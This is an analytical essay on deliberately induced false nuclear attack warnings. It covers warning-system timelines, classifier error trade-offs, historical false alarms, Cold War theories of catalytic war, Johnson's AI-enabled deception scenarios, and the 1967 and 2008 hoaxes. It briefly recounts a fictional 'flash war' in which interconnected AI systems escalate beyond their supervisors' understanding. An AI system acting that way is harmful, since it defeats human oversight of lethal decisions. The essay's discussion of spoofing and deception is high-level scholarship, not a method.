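# False attack warnings caused on purpose: adversarial spoofing, learned classifiers and catalytic war

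## What is an attack warning, and what would it mean to cause a false one on purpose?

An attack warning is a report, based on sensor data, that enemy weapons are on their way. Nuclear-armed states run satellites, radars and command posts to produce such reports within minutes, so that a government can move its leaders, get its bombers off the ground and, if it chooses, fire its own missiles before the incoming ones land. These systems have raised false alarms almost from the start. In 1960, an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and the system reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

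An *induced false alarm* is a false attack warning that somebody causes on purpose. Suppose two nuclear powers are three weeks into a crisis, and a warning centre in one of them receives a false report that forty missiles have left the other's silos. A group with ties to neither government has fed the report into the system, and it is counting on the warned country to fire before anyone finds out. If it does, the result is what strategists call a *catalytic war*, a war between two powers that a third party deliberately sets off. Whether such a plan could work depends on what happens between the sensor and the launch order.

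### From rocket plume to president

Most public information about this chain concerns the United States. The US chain begins with the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, which watch the whole surface of the Earth for the heat of rocket exhaust. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of US launch authority, puts detection at almost the moment of launch, while *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) puts it minutes after liftoff. The satellites detect infrared light and cannot see a warhead or tell what anyone intends.

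Radars detect a missile later, because it first has to climb above their horizon. Five American radar sites, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, track the object itself and estimate where it came from and where it will land. According to Knight-Boyle, they could detect an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch site.

The military then compares the two kinds of report. Infrared sensors detect a hot plume and radar detects a solid object in flight, so whatever misleads the infrared sensor won't necessarily mislead the radar. This is the reason for the rule of *dual phenomenology*, which requires two kinds of sensor using different physics to agree before anyone believes in an attack.

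Human crews make the comparison at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command in Colorado, and at US Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces. They judge how confident they are that the attack is real. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) presents a fictional scenario, based on open sources, in which the operator has less than two minutes to do this. If confidence is high enough, officers bring increasingly senior people into a conference call. The president usually joins last, although in a massive surprise attack the duty officers would probably bring the president in at once.

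Only the president can order a US nuclear launch. Long-range missiles from Russia take about 30 minutes to arrive, and submarine-launched missiles fired from closer might take about 15. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' estimates that the president would have under ten minutes to review the information and decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three minutes at best. Falcone and colleagues allow at least five minutes at the end for the launch itself. The table combines these figures. Its steps overlap, so the rows do not add up to the flight time. The ten minutes in the right-hand column is the 15-minute flight time minus five minutes for the launch.

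| Step | Long-range missile (about 30 minutes) | Submarine-launched missile (about 15 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the plume | Almost at once, or within minutes | The same |
| Radars detect the missile | About 10 minutes after launch | Within minutes of launch |
| Crews assess the first report | Under 2 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| President decides | 2 to 10 minutes | Whatever remains of about 10 minutes, after the steps above |
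| Order goes out, land-based missiles leave | At least 5 minutes | At least 5 minutes |

Russia's position has at times been worse. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that American submarine missiles coming from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after Russian radars first detected them. Missiles coming from the Pacific, where Russia then had a gap in its coverage, would have arrived without warning.

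The ten minutes before radar contact could help someone trying to fake an attack. Radar screens would be empty during that time even in a real attack, so an empty screen can't show that the warning is false. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under this pressure might order a launch before the radars could provide any information.

*Launch on warning* means firing in response to sensor reports before any enemy weapon has landed. American officials prefer the phrase "launch under attack". According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), both postures entered US war plans in the Carter and Reagan years. Supporters argue that land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, so an enemy who strikes first might destroy them before they can be used. Critics reply that the hurry could start a war by mistake, and that the president cannot take back a launch order. According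 to the Congressional Research Service, defenders answer that a president can always choose to wait, and that no president is likely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. They may well be right about ambiguous data, but a deceiver would try to supply data that looked unambiguous.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Before any of these people see a warning, a computer program called a *classifier* has usually flagged the event. The classifier combines measurements, such as the brightness, duration and speed of a hot spot, into a score for how closely the event resembles a missile launch. A score above a set *threshold* triggers an alarm. If the threshold is 70 out of 100, an event that scores 71 appears on the operator's screen as a possible attack, and one that scores 69 does not.

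Engineers write the rules for older classifiers or store a catalogue of known missiles for comparison. A *learned classifier* derives its rules from examples that people have sorted into attacks and harmless events. Both kinds use the score and the threshold in the same way.

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a harmless event that it reports as an attack, and a *false negative* is a real attack that it fails to report. With a given classifier, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. In the invented figures below, a satellite system has observed 10 real attacks and 10,000 harmless events, such as fires and sunlit clouds.

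| Threshold | Real attacks reported | Real attacks missed (false negatives) | Harmless events reported as attacks (false positives) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 75% |
| 70 | 9 | 1 | 50 | 15% |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 600 | under 2% |

A country that fears a surprise attack will want the bottom row, and will have to sort out many false alarms as a result. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two US senators sent to investigate a run of such alarms, described the balance between missing launches and overwhelming crews with alarms as a continuing problem in their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Designers can also build this trade-off into the hardware. According to Forden and colleagues' reconstruction, Soviet engineers chose infrared wavelengths at which a missile can't be seen for about the first minute of flight, because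 reflected sunlight causes fewer false alarms at those wavelengths.

Air defence crews face the same choice with less time to make it. Messmer (2025) recalls in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, with human operators in the loop.

The last column of the table depends heavily on the *base rate*, meaning how common real attacks are among all the events the system examines. Keep the threshold at 70, but suppose that there was one real attack among the 10,000 harmless events instead of ten. The classifier is exactly as good as before, yet fewer than 2% of its alarms are now real. (Working from a base rate and a new piece of evidence to a revised probability is called Bayesian updating.)

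The base rate of nuclear attack on North America is so far zero. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences among the American command posts in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Officers called another 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. None of those 147 events was an attack. Four led to a "threat assessment conference" with senior commanders. Nobody had ever called a "missile attack conference", which would have brought in the president.

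Figures like these may reassure one crew into dismissing alarms and another into trusting the machine too much. Falcone and colleagues worry about excessive trust because attacks are so rare that a system reporting "no attack" is right almost every time, which makes it look more accurate than it is.

A false positive rate is less informative about induced alarms, because it measures how often nature and chance produce something that scores above the threshold, whereas an opponent can choose what to produce. If even one kind of harmless event in ten thousand gets a high score, the opponent needs only to find that kind and produce it. Lowering the threshold reduces the risk of missing a real attack, but it also makes such an event easier to find.

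### Accident, inadvertence and intent

A false signal could start a war in three ways, which differ in how the signal came about. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) uses a distinction common in the study of escalation. *Accidental* escalation happens when a state does something it did not mean to do, because of a malfunction, human error or weak control over its forces. *Inadvertent* escalation happens when a state acts on purpose but does not know that the act crosses a line for its adversary.

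For warnings, an accident is a signal caused by a fault, such as a broken component. Inadvertence is a real act, done for some other reason, that the warned side misreads. In March 1980, for example, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as troop training, and the possible impact points of one seemed to include the United States. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, lists this among the events that brought senior commanders onto a call. Intent is the remaining case, in which someone produces the signal so that the warned side will misread it.

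The crew at the console can't tell these kinds of false warning apart by looking, and with ten minutes to go the difference may not matter to them. It matters a great deal afterwards, because engineers can replace a faulty part and governments can agree to announce their test launches, but an opponent whose method has stopped working can look for another.

### Four alarms that nobody intended

Four false alarms come up again and again in discussions of nuclear risk.

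On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet missile attack, and the simulation got into the live warning display. In the popular version, someone loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive says this is a distortion, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. Raw satellite data showed no launches, and according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the radar sites detected no missiles either.

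On **3 and 6 June 1980**, a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment put the digit 2 at random into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Officers dismissed the warnings within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern and different command posts were receiving different figures. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a U.S. Department of Defense memo to President Carter, links the same component to a six-second alarm on 28 May.

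On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite indicated five missile launches from the United States, probably because high clouds over a Montana missile field had reflected sunlight into its sensors. According to Forden and colleagues, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. He also had no confirmation from radar, and he reported a false alarm.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights, and a computer matched its speed and altitude to those of an American Trident submarine missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice did not reach the right people (Wright, 2015, *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*). Russian officers tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert, and their satellites would have shown them that no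 land-based American missiles were in flight.

By the definitions above, the Norwegian rocket was a case of inadvertence, since people launched it on purpose and the warned side misread it. The others were accidents. Although nobody caused any of these false warnings on purpose, each is a published example of a signal that a real warning system accepted for a while, and an opponent might try to reproduce it.

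The four false warnings also started at different points in the chain. In 1983 the error began in the satellite's view of the Earth. In 1995 the Russian radars measured a real object correctly, but the error came in matching that measurement to a missile type. In 1979 the sensors played no part, because the attack existed only inside NORAD's computers. The 1980 chip was further along the chain, in the equipment that sent finished reports to the command posts.

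It is harder to judge how much comfort to take from the way people caught these errors, since some of the clues were there only because no one had designed the signal. Random 2s and a five-missile attack do not look like a war plan, but someone composing a false attack would presumably avoid both. The 1979 alarm, which came from software written to resemble a Soviet strike, gives an idea of what a composed attack is like. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, heard first that 250 missiles were coming and then that it was 2,200. By his later account, he was a minute away from telephoning the president when word came that other warning systems had detected nothing.

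Disagreement among sensors is a more reliable sign of a false warning, since an opponent would have to deceive several systems at once and make the false signals agree. But its value depends on timing. Soviet radars in 1983 could give about 15 minutes' warning of a missile that took roughly 30 to arrive, so they would have detected nothing during the first half of a real attack. The lack of radar confirmation was therefore weaker evidence of a false alarm when Petrov had to judge the warning than it looks in hindsight.

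It is also easy to overstate how close these episodes came to war. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who co-wrote the 2000 study, said in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) that nobody would have launched on the 1983 data. Petrov was several layers down the chain of command, and Podvig says Soviet procedure called for direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before the decision to fire. Accounts of the 1995 episode conflict. *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) includes both a former CIA official's judgment that it was the most dangerous moment of the missile age and Podvig's rating of three out of ten. Podvig doubts that the alarm even reached President Yeltsin that day. Hart and Goldwater were also firm that the United States had not been close to war in June 1980.

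These judgements seem sound for the alarms that actually happened, whose timing was also accidental. They apply less well to an induced alarm, because an instigator can wait for a tense period. Relations between Washington and Moscow were relaxed in January 1995, and Wright thinks the same rocket could have been much more dangerous had they been tense.

### The rival and the third party

Two kinds of instigator might want to cause a false warning. The *rival* is the country that would appear to be attacking. A *third party* is a state or group other than the warned country and the apparent attacker. Falcone and colleagues argue that a nuclear-armed rival would more likely try to hide real missiles, to shorten the time its victim has to respond. They think false missiles would more likely come from a weaker state or a terrorist group that hoped to set two nuclear powers against each other.

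The reasoning is that a rival who makes a false attack of its own appear on the other side's screens invites retaliation against itself. That is a strong reason not to do it during a crisis, but a weaker one against small provocations in quiet times, which might teach the rival how the other side's crews react or wear down their trust in the equipment. A third party would not be the target of the retaliation, but it risks one of the two powers discovering that it sent the signal.

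## What did Cold War strategists mean by catalytic war?

Strategists were already writing about third parties of this kind in 1960, when Herman Kahn discussed catalytic war in *On Thermonuclear War*. Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In his writing of the early 1960s, catalytic war is one of four ways a nuclear war might begin, along with accident, miscalculation and a deliberate decision by one of the two powers.

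The name comes from chemistry. A catalyst sets off a reaction between other substances and comes out of it unchanged, and the instigator of a catalytic war likewise hopes to come through unharmed. James Johnson, a scholar of international relations who has revived the idea, wrote in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the main Cold War fear was of a small or new nuclear power. Such a state would deliberately start a major exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. (Political scientists also use "catalytic" for a different idea, a small nuclear state's attempt to draw a powerful patron into a crisis on its side.)

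Strategists therefore imagined an instigator that owned a real bomb. It might explode the bomb in an American port and leave Washington to blame Moscow. For the plan to work, the bomb had to reach its target, and the victim had to blame the wrong country and hit back before discovering the mistake. If each of these three steps independently had an even chance of success, the plan would work one time in eight. In this version the attack was real and the victim was wrong only about who had made it, whereas an induced false alarm needs neither a bomb nor an attack.

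The worry grew with the number of nuclear states. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb by the mid-1950s, France tested one in February 1960, and nobody knew who would be next. Writers on arms control called this the *Nth country problem*, with N standing for the next nuclear state. Besides catalytic war, they worried about local nuclear wars and about accidents in states with little experience of handling the weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy said there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s.

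A simple count shows why additional nuclear states seemed to matter so much. Catalytic war, in the Cold War sense, requires two nuclear powers and a third that provokes them into fighting each other, so *n* nuclear states allow *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 arrangements. That is 3 with three states, 12 with four and 3,420 with twenty. Most are implausible. Britain, for example, has no reason to provoke a war between France and the United States. But the number of plausible arrangements probably also grows faster than the number of states.

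The subject soon reached academic journals. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962), an eighteen-page paper, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*.

### The Soviet proposal of 1970

Eight years later the Soviet Union raised the idea of catalytic war with the United States, in different words, at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Vienna. A note to *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970) quotes a telegram of 30 April from the letter's writer, Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, summarising the requests of his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov. Semenov wanted measures against accidental and unauthorised launches, and agreed courses of action if one happened. He also wanted measures to make war less likely "through provocative attack by a third party".

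Semenov's only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol. Such a limit might have helped guard against provocation, because a launch from the open ocean does not reveal whose submarine fired the missile. If both powers kept their submarines out of certain waters, either could more credibly deny having fired a missile from there. But the limit could also have pushed American submarines farther from the Soviet coast and given Moscow more warning time, which the Soviet side would have wanted anyway.

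By early July Semenov had gone further in a note he handed to Smith at a concert. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, raised the note with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 9 July, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation* published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Kissinger said the note seemed almost to suggest a form of alliance between the two countries against others that had engaged in provocative acts.

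Such an alliance has some logic as a defence against catalytic war. The instigator hopes to stand aside while two larger powers destroy each other, and a promise that both would turn on it would spoil that hope, provided they could agree on who it was. The alliance would also have been a large political commitment. Kissinger told Dobrynin that he saw no undue problem with technical means for one side to notify the other of an incident, but that the proposed political cooperation would significantly change international relations as they had developed since 1945.

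Dobrynin backed down at once. He said the delegation in Vienna had drafted the wording, that he had feared people would read too much into it, and that Moscow would not insist on the clause. Later in the conversation Kissinger said that Nixon had read Semenov's paper with the greatest care and thought such an important political matter should not be handled within SALT. Kissinger used this argument to press for a summit between the two leaders. Washington had been wary of joint arrangements for some time. In May it had instructed Smith's delegation to revise a draft statement so that nobody could take it to imply joint systems for dealing with accidental launches, according to the National Security Archive's *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT*, a declassified government paper.

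Kissinger and Dobrynin didn't name the most likely provocateur when they discussed the note, but it was fairly clearly China. China had tested a bomb in 1964 and fought Soviet troops on their border in 1969. In June 1970 Kissinger reported to Nixon that the limited agreement Moscow had in mind would allow missile defences only against attacks by third countries. Nixon underlined the sentence and wrote "very significant! China" beside it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

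The United States resumed its own talks with China in December 1969. Papers in the Office of the Historian's *Expansion of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel and Further Discussions on the Middle East* show that Nixon ordered that nobody tell Dobrynin about them, although the previous administration had routinely given the Soviet embassy detailed records of such talks. The same month, Kissinger sent Nixon a paper on Soviet policy, which he called speculative. It suggested that Moscow had been trying to impress Beijing with the prospect of a Soviet–American rapprochement at China's expense, and that Moscow might regard SALT as a kind of insurance against an American reaction if the Soviet Union took punitive measures against China. On that reading, a clause about provocative attack would have put the United States on Moscow's side against a government with which it had just reopened talks.

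It is hard to tell how much the Soviet leaders feared a catalytic war. Dobrynin said that an agreement on provocative attack was what mattered politically to Moscow. But he gave up the wording easily, and the note Moscow sent to Nixon that same week referred only to "accidental or unsanctioned use of nuclear weapons", with no mention of third parties. A government that seriously expected China to start a war between the superpowers would presumably have held out longer. The diplomatic motive looks at least as strong as the military one. The two governments put their measures on accidents into a separate agreement, signed in 1971, without any promise of joint action against a third country.

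### Why many thought it unworkable

Catalytic war never happened, and Johnson (2021) notes in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that many considered the concept unworkable. The usual reasons roughly match the three steps of the bomb plot.

Very few third parties could have carried it out. In 1970 China was the only nuclear state hostile to both superpowers, and it had no missile that could reach the continental United States. Nuclear weapons have since spread much more slowly than Kennedy feared, and nine states have them today. No terrorist group is known to have one, and Johnson's essay says many people dismiss the idea of catalytic war because terrorists are unlikely to get one. This is a good argument against a plot that requires a bomb. It is much weaker against a plot that requires only a convincing false report, because any capable state or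 group could then instigate it, with or without nuclear weapons.

A ballistic missile also gives away its origin to satellites and radars, so one fired from western China would not look like one from Montana. This argument was weaker when Kahn was writing, because no working system of satellites yet watched for launches, and it has never covered every means of delivery. A bomb on a ship or an aircraft leaves no such track, and a submarine can fire from waters that several navies use. (Few countries other than the superpowers have ever had missile submarines, which limits that exception.)

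In a forged warning, the launch site is forged too. A forger could make an attack look Soviet, as the software behind the November 1979 alarm did, and the victim would have no real missile to trace. Tracing would help only indirectly, when sensors the forger had not reached detected no launches from the supposed sites.

The last argument is that a government whose weapons can survive a first strike has time to find out who attacked it. The American delegation in Vienna took this position, but the National Security Archive paper shows that it settled little. On 27 April 1970 Semenov said that, because of early-warning systems, a country's silos might already be empty when enemy missiles arrived. On 12 May Smith asked whether this meant that a government should fire its land-based missiles solely in response to signals that could be wrong. He said that the United States emphasised survivable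 forces partly to avoid having to launch on warning, because doing so would increase the risk of an unwanted war.

The Soviet reaction surprised the Americans. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer in Vienna, complained privately to his American counterpart, General Royal Allison, that the United States had raised the matter at all. He said that Allison, as a military man, should know the answer. When Allison denied it, Ogarkov claimed that Soviet forces had been using a doctrine from American manuals. The American delegation concluded that the Soviets might wrongly believe the United States had a launch-on-warning policy. It thought the error needed correcting, although the paper also noted that Soviet uncertainty might have some deterrent value.

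On 19 May Smith quoted Melvin Laird, the US secretary of defense, who had called launching on warning "a very dangerous strategy" and hoped no administration would ever adopt it. Semenov thanked him for the clarification, and a member of the Soviet delegation later said that his side considered the question closed. Within about a decade, however, US war plans included both launch on warning and launch under attack, even though the United States still had its survivable submarines. Such forces allow a government to wait, but it can still plan to fire early, for instance to save its land-based missiles.

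Waiting is also a much better defence against a forged attack than against a real bomb. If a government refuses to fire until a weapon has exploded on its territory, a false alarm cannot provoke it into firing, but a third party with a bomb still could. A false alarm is easier to stage than the old plot because it needs no bomb, but it is also easier to defeat, at least for a country that feels able to absorb the first blow. Johnson's Modern War Institute essay points to North Korea, Pakistan and India as states that might feel more pressure to escalate, because their command systems and safeguards are less robust or because they believe their survival is at stake.

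### Catalytic war without a bomb

In his 2021 article and his later book *AI and the Bomb* (2023), Johnson drops the assumption that the instigator needs a nuclear weapon. The instigator needs only a way to corrupt the information on which two nuclear powers act. Johnson argues that deliberately setting off a chain of action and retaliation between them is becoming a more accessible alternative to acquiring a bomb or building a crude one.

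The Modern War Institute essay describes two broad ways of doing this. A third party might use AI-assisted hacking against early-warning satellites and radars, or against the systems that carry their data. Or it might manipulate the information around the warning system with fabricated videos, false news and floods of social media posts. Either would be most dangerous in a crisis, when weapons are on high alert and leaders have little time. The danger would be even greater if communications had failed or if a government had delegated launch authority, for example to submarine commanders.

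Much of the argument is psychological. People who face too much information and unfamiliar machines tend to rely on fast, intuitive judgements, and in a crisis they tend to see what they expect. Johnson adds *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output without understanding its limits. An operator who trusts the system too much may miss a false positive, and an official who already expects an attack may not look very hard for reasons to doubt it. He also thinks leaders overwhelmed by data may become more willing to take risks.

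In what he calls a "double-sided catalytic attack", the instigator deceives both countries at once and convinces each that the other is responsible. In the simpler plot, only one side receives a false warning, so the other can truthfully say over the telephone that it has seen nothing unusual. The double-sided attack would remove this weakness, because each government would be hearing a denial from a country it believes has just attacked it.

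But the instigator now has to deceive both countries. If each deception independently had a one in five chance of working, both would work one time in twenty-five. Deceiving one country might help deceive the other, because a country that believes it is under attack will put its forces on alert, and its rival will detect real preparations. The instigator is also more likely to be discovered, because investigators in either country might find the intrusion, and the two governments could compare their findings if they were still talking.

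Johnson illustrates the argument with three fictional scenarios:

- **A false-flag cyber operation.** A non-state group manipulates data, floods social media or spoofs signals, and two rival states each take the operation for the other's work. One believes an attack is coming and strikes first, and its rival sees unprovoked aggression.
- **Faked movements of mobile missiles.** During a tense period, a third party spreads false satellite images, 3D models and location data that seem to show one state's missile launchers on the move. The other state cannot verify them, its military presses for a response, and it launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike.
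- **A deepfake of enemy commanders.** A state hires hackers to produce a video in which another country's senior officers plan a surprise attack. The hackers leak it into the intelligence systems of that country's nuclear-armed rival, which partly rely on AI. The rival strikes, and the country whose officers appeared in the video escalates because it fears losing its leadership and its chance to act first.

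Johnson acknowledges that the story of the mobile missiles could end differently. AI tools built to detect fakes might expose the images as fake in time, or the accused state might reassure its rival through diplomacy.

Of the three scenarios, only the false-flag operation might involve feeding false signals to a sensor, and that is one of several options. Johnson titles the mobile-missile scenario "Cyberterrorism vs. Nuclear Early Warning System", but nobody in it tampers with an early-warning system. The government receives the false evidence from outside, as images and location data. A forged launch warning would give leaders only minutes to act, whereas a video or a report of moving launchers leaves them more time to check it and lets them respond with something less than a strike, such as dispersing their own forces. All three stories contain little detail about a government's decision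 to attack first, though an actual plot would be most likely to fail at that point.

The real cases in the essay show that false information spreads and sometimes reaches senior officials. Johnson opens with a fake news report in 2016 that led Pakistan's defence minister to remind Israel that Pakistan also has nuclear weapons. He also cites fake text messages sent to residents of a Louisiana parish in 2014 about toxic fumes from a chemical plant, and a fabricated video that circulated on Russian social media in 2017, in which an American B-52 had supposedly dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania by accident. None of these hoaxes involved a false signal in a warning system, and Johnson describes no military response to any of them.

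His other examples come closer to nuclear war but lack an instigator. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, he writes, the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack, a mistake he blames on inadequate checks. He also uses the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, which combined a terrorist attack, disputed territory, growing arsenals and feverish social media. He says it is easy to imagine how a motivated actor might have set off a nuclear crisis in those conditions. He is probably right, but the case provides only a plausible setting for a catalytic plot and no evidence of one.

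Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) called the book the most important on preventing nuclear war in recent years and did not dispute the catalytic argument. The review focuses on the book's opening story, a "flash war" in which China and the United States use nuclear weapons after less than two hours of escalation, and nobody on either side can explain afterwards what happened. The review takes the story to show how AI systems connected to one another could make escalation incomprehensible to the people supervising them. Such a war would be accidental or inadvertent. The case for a deliberate instigator needs separate support, because someone who wants a particular war must be able to predict, at least roughly, how the deceived governments will behave.

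Johnson reports in his essay that experts disagree about how AI will affect nuclear command systems. Several expect it to make them safer by giving leaders a clearer picture of events and reducing information overload, while others expect it to create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit. He suggests that governments could use social media, which carries the hoax in his scenarios, as an independent source for checking whether a threat is real.

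The more serious objection concerns the last step, from believing a warning to launching. Leaders can choose to wait, as Podvig thinks the Soviet leadership would have done in 1983. Johnson would answer that people under enough pressure do not reason so calmly, and the 2021 article limits its strongest claim to "irrational (or sub-rational) conditions". That restriction makes the argument much easier to defend, but the argument then depends heavily on how often leaders facing a possible nuclear attack stop reasoning carefully, and hoaxes about chemical plants are poor evidence on that.

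Johnson also concedes that hacking early-warning satellites or radars would probably be beyond opportunistic and less sophisticated non-state groups, although he expects AI and autonomous systems to make it easier. For now, then, the most likely instigator of a forged launch warning is a state or a state-backed group. A state has more skill and money for such a plot than a small group does, but it also has territory and a government that either victim could strike if it discovered who was responsible.

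## Has anyone tried to set off a false war alarm?

At least one person seems to have tried to set off a false war alarm, using a mobile phone in a prison cell. The documented cases are cruder than the forged launch warnings that worry Johnson. In each, a false report of troop movements, threats or speeches reached officials or the public by an ordinary route, such as a telephone call, a news website or a message from an ally. Recipients had hours or days to check the reports. These cases are useful mainly as evidence of how governments behave when someone gives them a false alarm.

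### The Soviet warning to Egypt, 1967

On 13 May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. American information indicated that this was untrue, according to the U.S. State Department's official history. The alleged force was about 11 brigades, though sources range from ten to thirteen, according to Parker's *The June War*. Egypt had signed a defence pact with Syria six months earlier, so a threat to Syria also concerned Egypt.

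In *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*, Elbahtimy found from Egyptian records and interviews that the warning arrived by at least three routes. Soviet officials told Anwar Sadat, then speaker of Egypt's parliament, when he stopped in Moscow. They also gave the warning to Egyptian intelligence and to the foreign ministry in Cairo. All three reports came from the same government, so their agreement was not independent confirmation, though it could look like it.

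One of the officials was Vladimir Semenov, then deputy foreign minister, who three years later asked the Americans in Vienna for measures against provocation by third parties. The CIA's *Soviet Policy and the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* (1970) describes an intercepted message to Cairo in which Semenov predicted an Israeli ground and air attack between 17 and 21 May. The Soviets also advised Egypt to be prepared, stay calm and avoid being drawn into a fight.

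Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, put his forces on alert, asked UN peacekeepers to leave the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel attacked on 5 June and won in six days. According to the CIA study, Israel reinforced its frontiers and mobilised its reserves only after Egypt began its build-up, so the false report helped cause the mobilisation it described.

Moscow tried to stop the escalation but failed. When an Egyptian delegation visited in late May, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told its leader that Egypt had already won politically and militarily, and asked what more it wanted. Semenov privately pleaded with an Egyptian deputy minister not to start a war. He astonished the deputy minister by saying that the Soviet Union was no match for the United States.

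It is much less clear whether the Soviets knew the report was false. In October 1966 they had made a similar charge, which a UN investigation did not support, while urging Egypt and Syria to keep calm. Three weeks later the two countries signed the pact, which suited Moscow. The CIA analyst thought it more likely than not that the Soviets either disbelieved the May report or had invented it. On this view, they hoped to push Egypt into protecting Syria or to frighten Syria into more caution. But the analyst could not establish where the report began, and allowed that Israel might have started the rumour to get Moscow to restrain Syria.

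A report by the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, which survives in a Polish record, supports a more innocent explanation. According to the Wilson Center, which published it, the report shows that throughout April and May the Kremlin suspected Israel of planning an attack and wanted to forestall it. Brezhnev was explaining a humiliating defeat for Soviet allies, so he had reason to make Soviet motives look defensive. But the suspicion had some basis, because Israeli leaders had been publicly threatening Syria.

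The historians Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argue that Moscow was manipulating events to bring about a war. Elbahtimy doubts this, because in the Egyptian accounts both Soviet politicians and generals urged restraint. Their urging is good evidence that they did not want a war, but weaker evidence that they believed their own warning, since a government might spread a false alarm to deter an attack and then be horrified by the result.

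The Soviet Union was a third party, but if it did not want the war, this was not a catalytic war. The report was also only one of the causes. Syria was pressing Nasser to show that the pact had value, and the king of Jordan had been taunting him for inaction.

### A telephone call to Pakistan's president, 2008

Late on 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attacks on Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. He threatened military action unless Pakistan immediately moved against those responsible. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn broke the story about a week later. It reported that the president's staff had put the call through without the usual checks. They should have taken a number and a message, consulted the foreign ministry and the Indian high commission, and called back.

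Pakistan's air force went to its highest alert for about a day, and fighters patrolled over the capital with live ammunition. The prime minister hurried back to Islamabad. An aircraft went to Delhi to collect Pakistan's foreign minister, who already had a seat on a flight home that evening. A senior security official told journalists that tens of thousands of troops might move from the Afghan border to the Indian one. A diplomat with knowledge of the calls confirmed the newspaper's account to Reuters. The published accounts mention no steps involving nuclear weapons.

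More calls ended the alarm. Pakistani officials contacted Washington, and the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, phoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night. He told her he had not spoken to Zardari. Tension eased by the following evening, although Rice flew to the region a few days later.

An Indian official's honest mistake nearly undermined the denial. According to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, which draws on leaked American cables, she told US diplomats on 1 December that Mukherjee had made the call, then corrected herself two days later. The US ambassador suspected that she had inferred a call from talking points that Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari rang. He concluded that Mukherjee had made no call.

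A year later Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in prison over the 2002 killing of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. Unnamed investigators said he had used a smuggled phone with a British SIM card. By their account, he first rang Mukherjee's office and claimed to be Zardari. Staff there began to verify this and told him the minister would be in touch. He then rang Zardari, and reportedly Pakistan's army chief. He also tried to reach Rice, but American security checks stopped him.

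If this is right, Sheikh tried a crude version of what Johnson calls a double-sided attack, in which the instigator deceives both countries. He tried the same trick on three governments in one night, and it worked only on the one whose staff had skipped the checks.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) reported that Pakistan's information minister had insisted the call came from a verified number at the Indian foreign ministry. The investigators explained this too, concluding that the call from the ministry was India's own check on the man claiming to be Zardari. If so, a sensible precaution by India made the threat look genuine to Pakistani officials.

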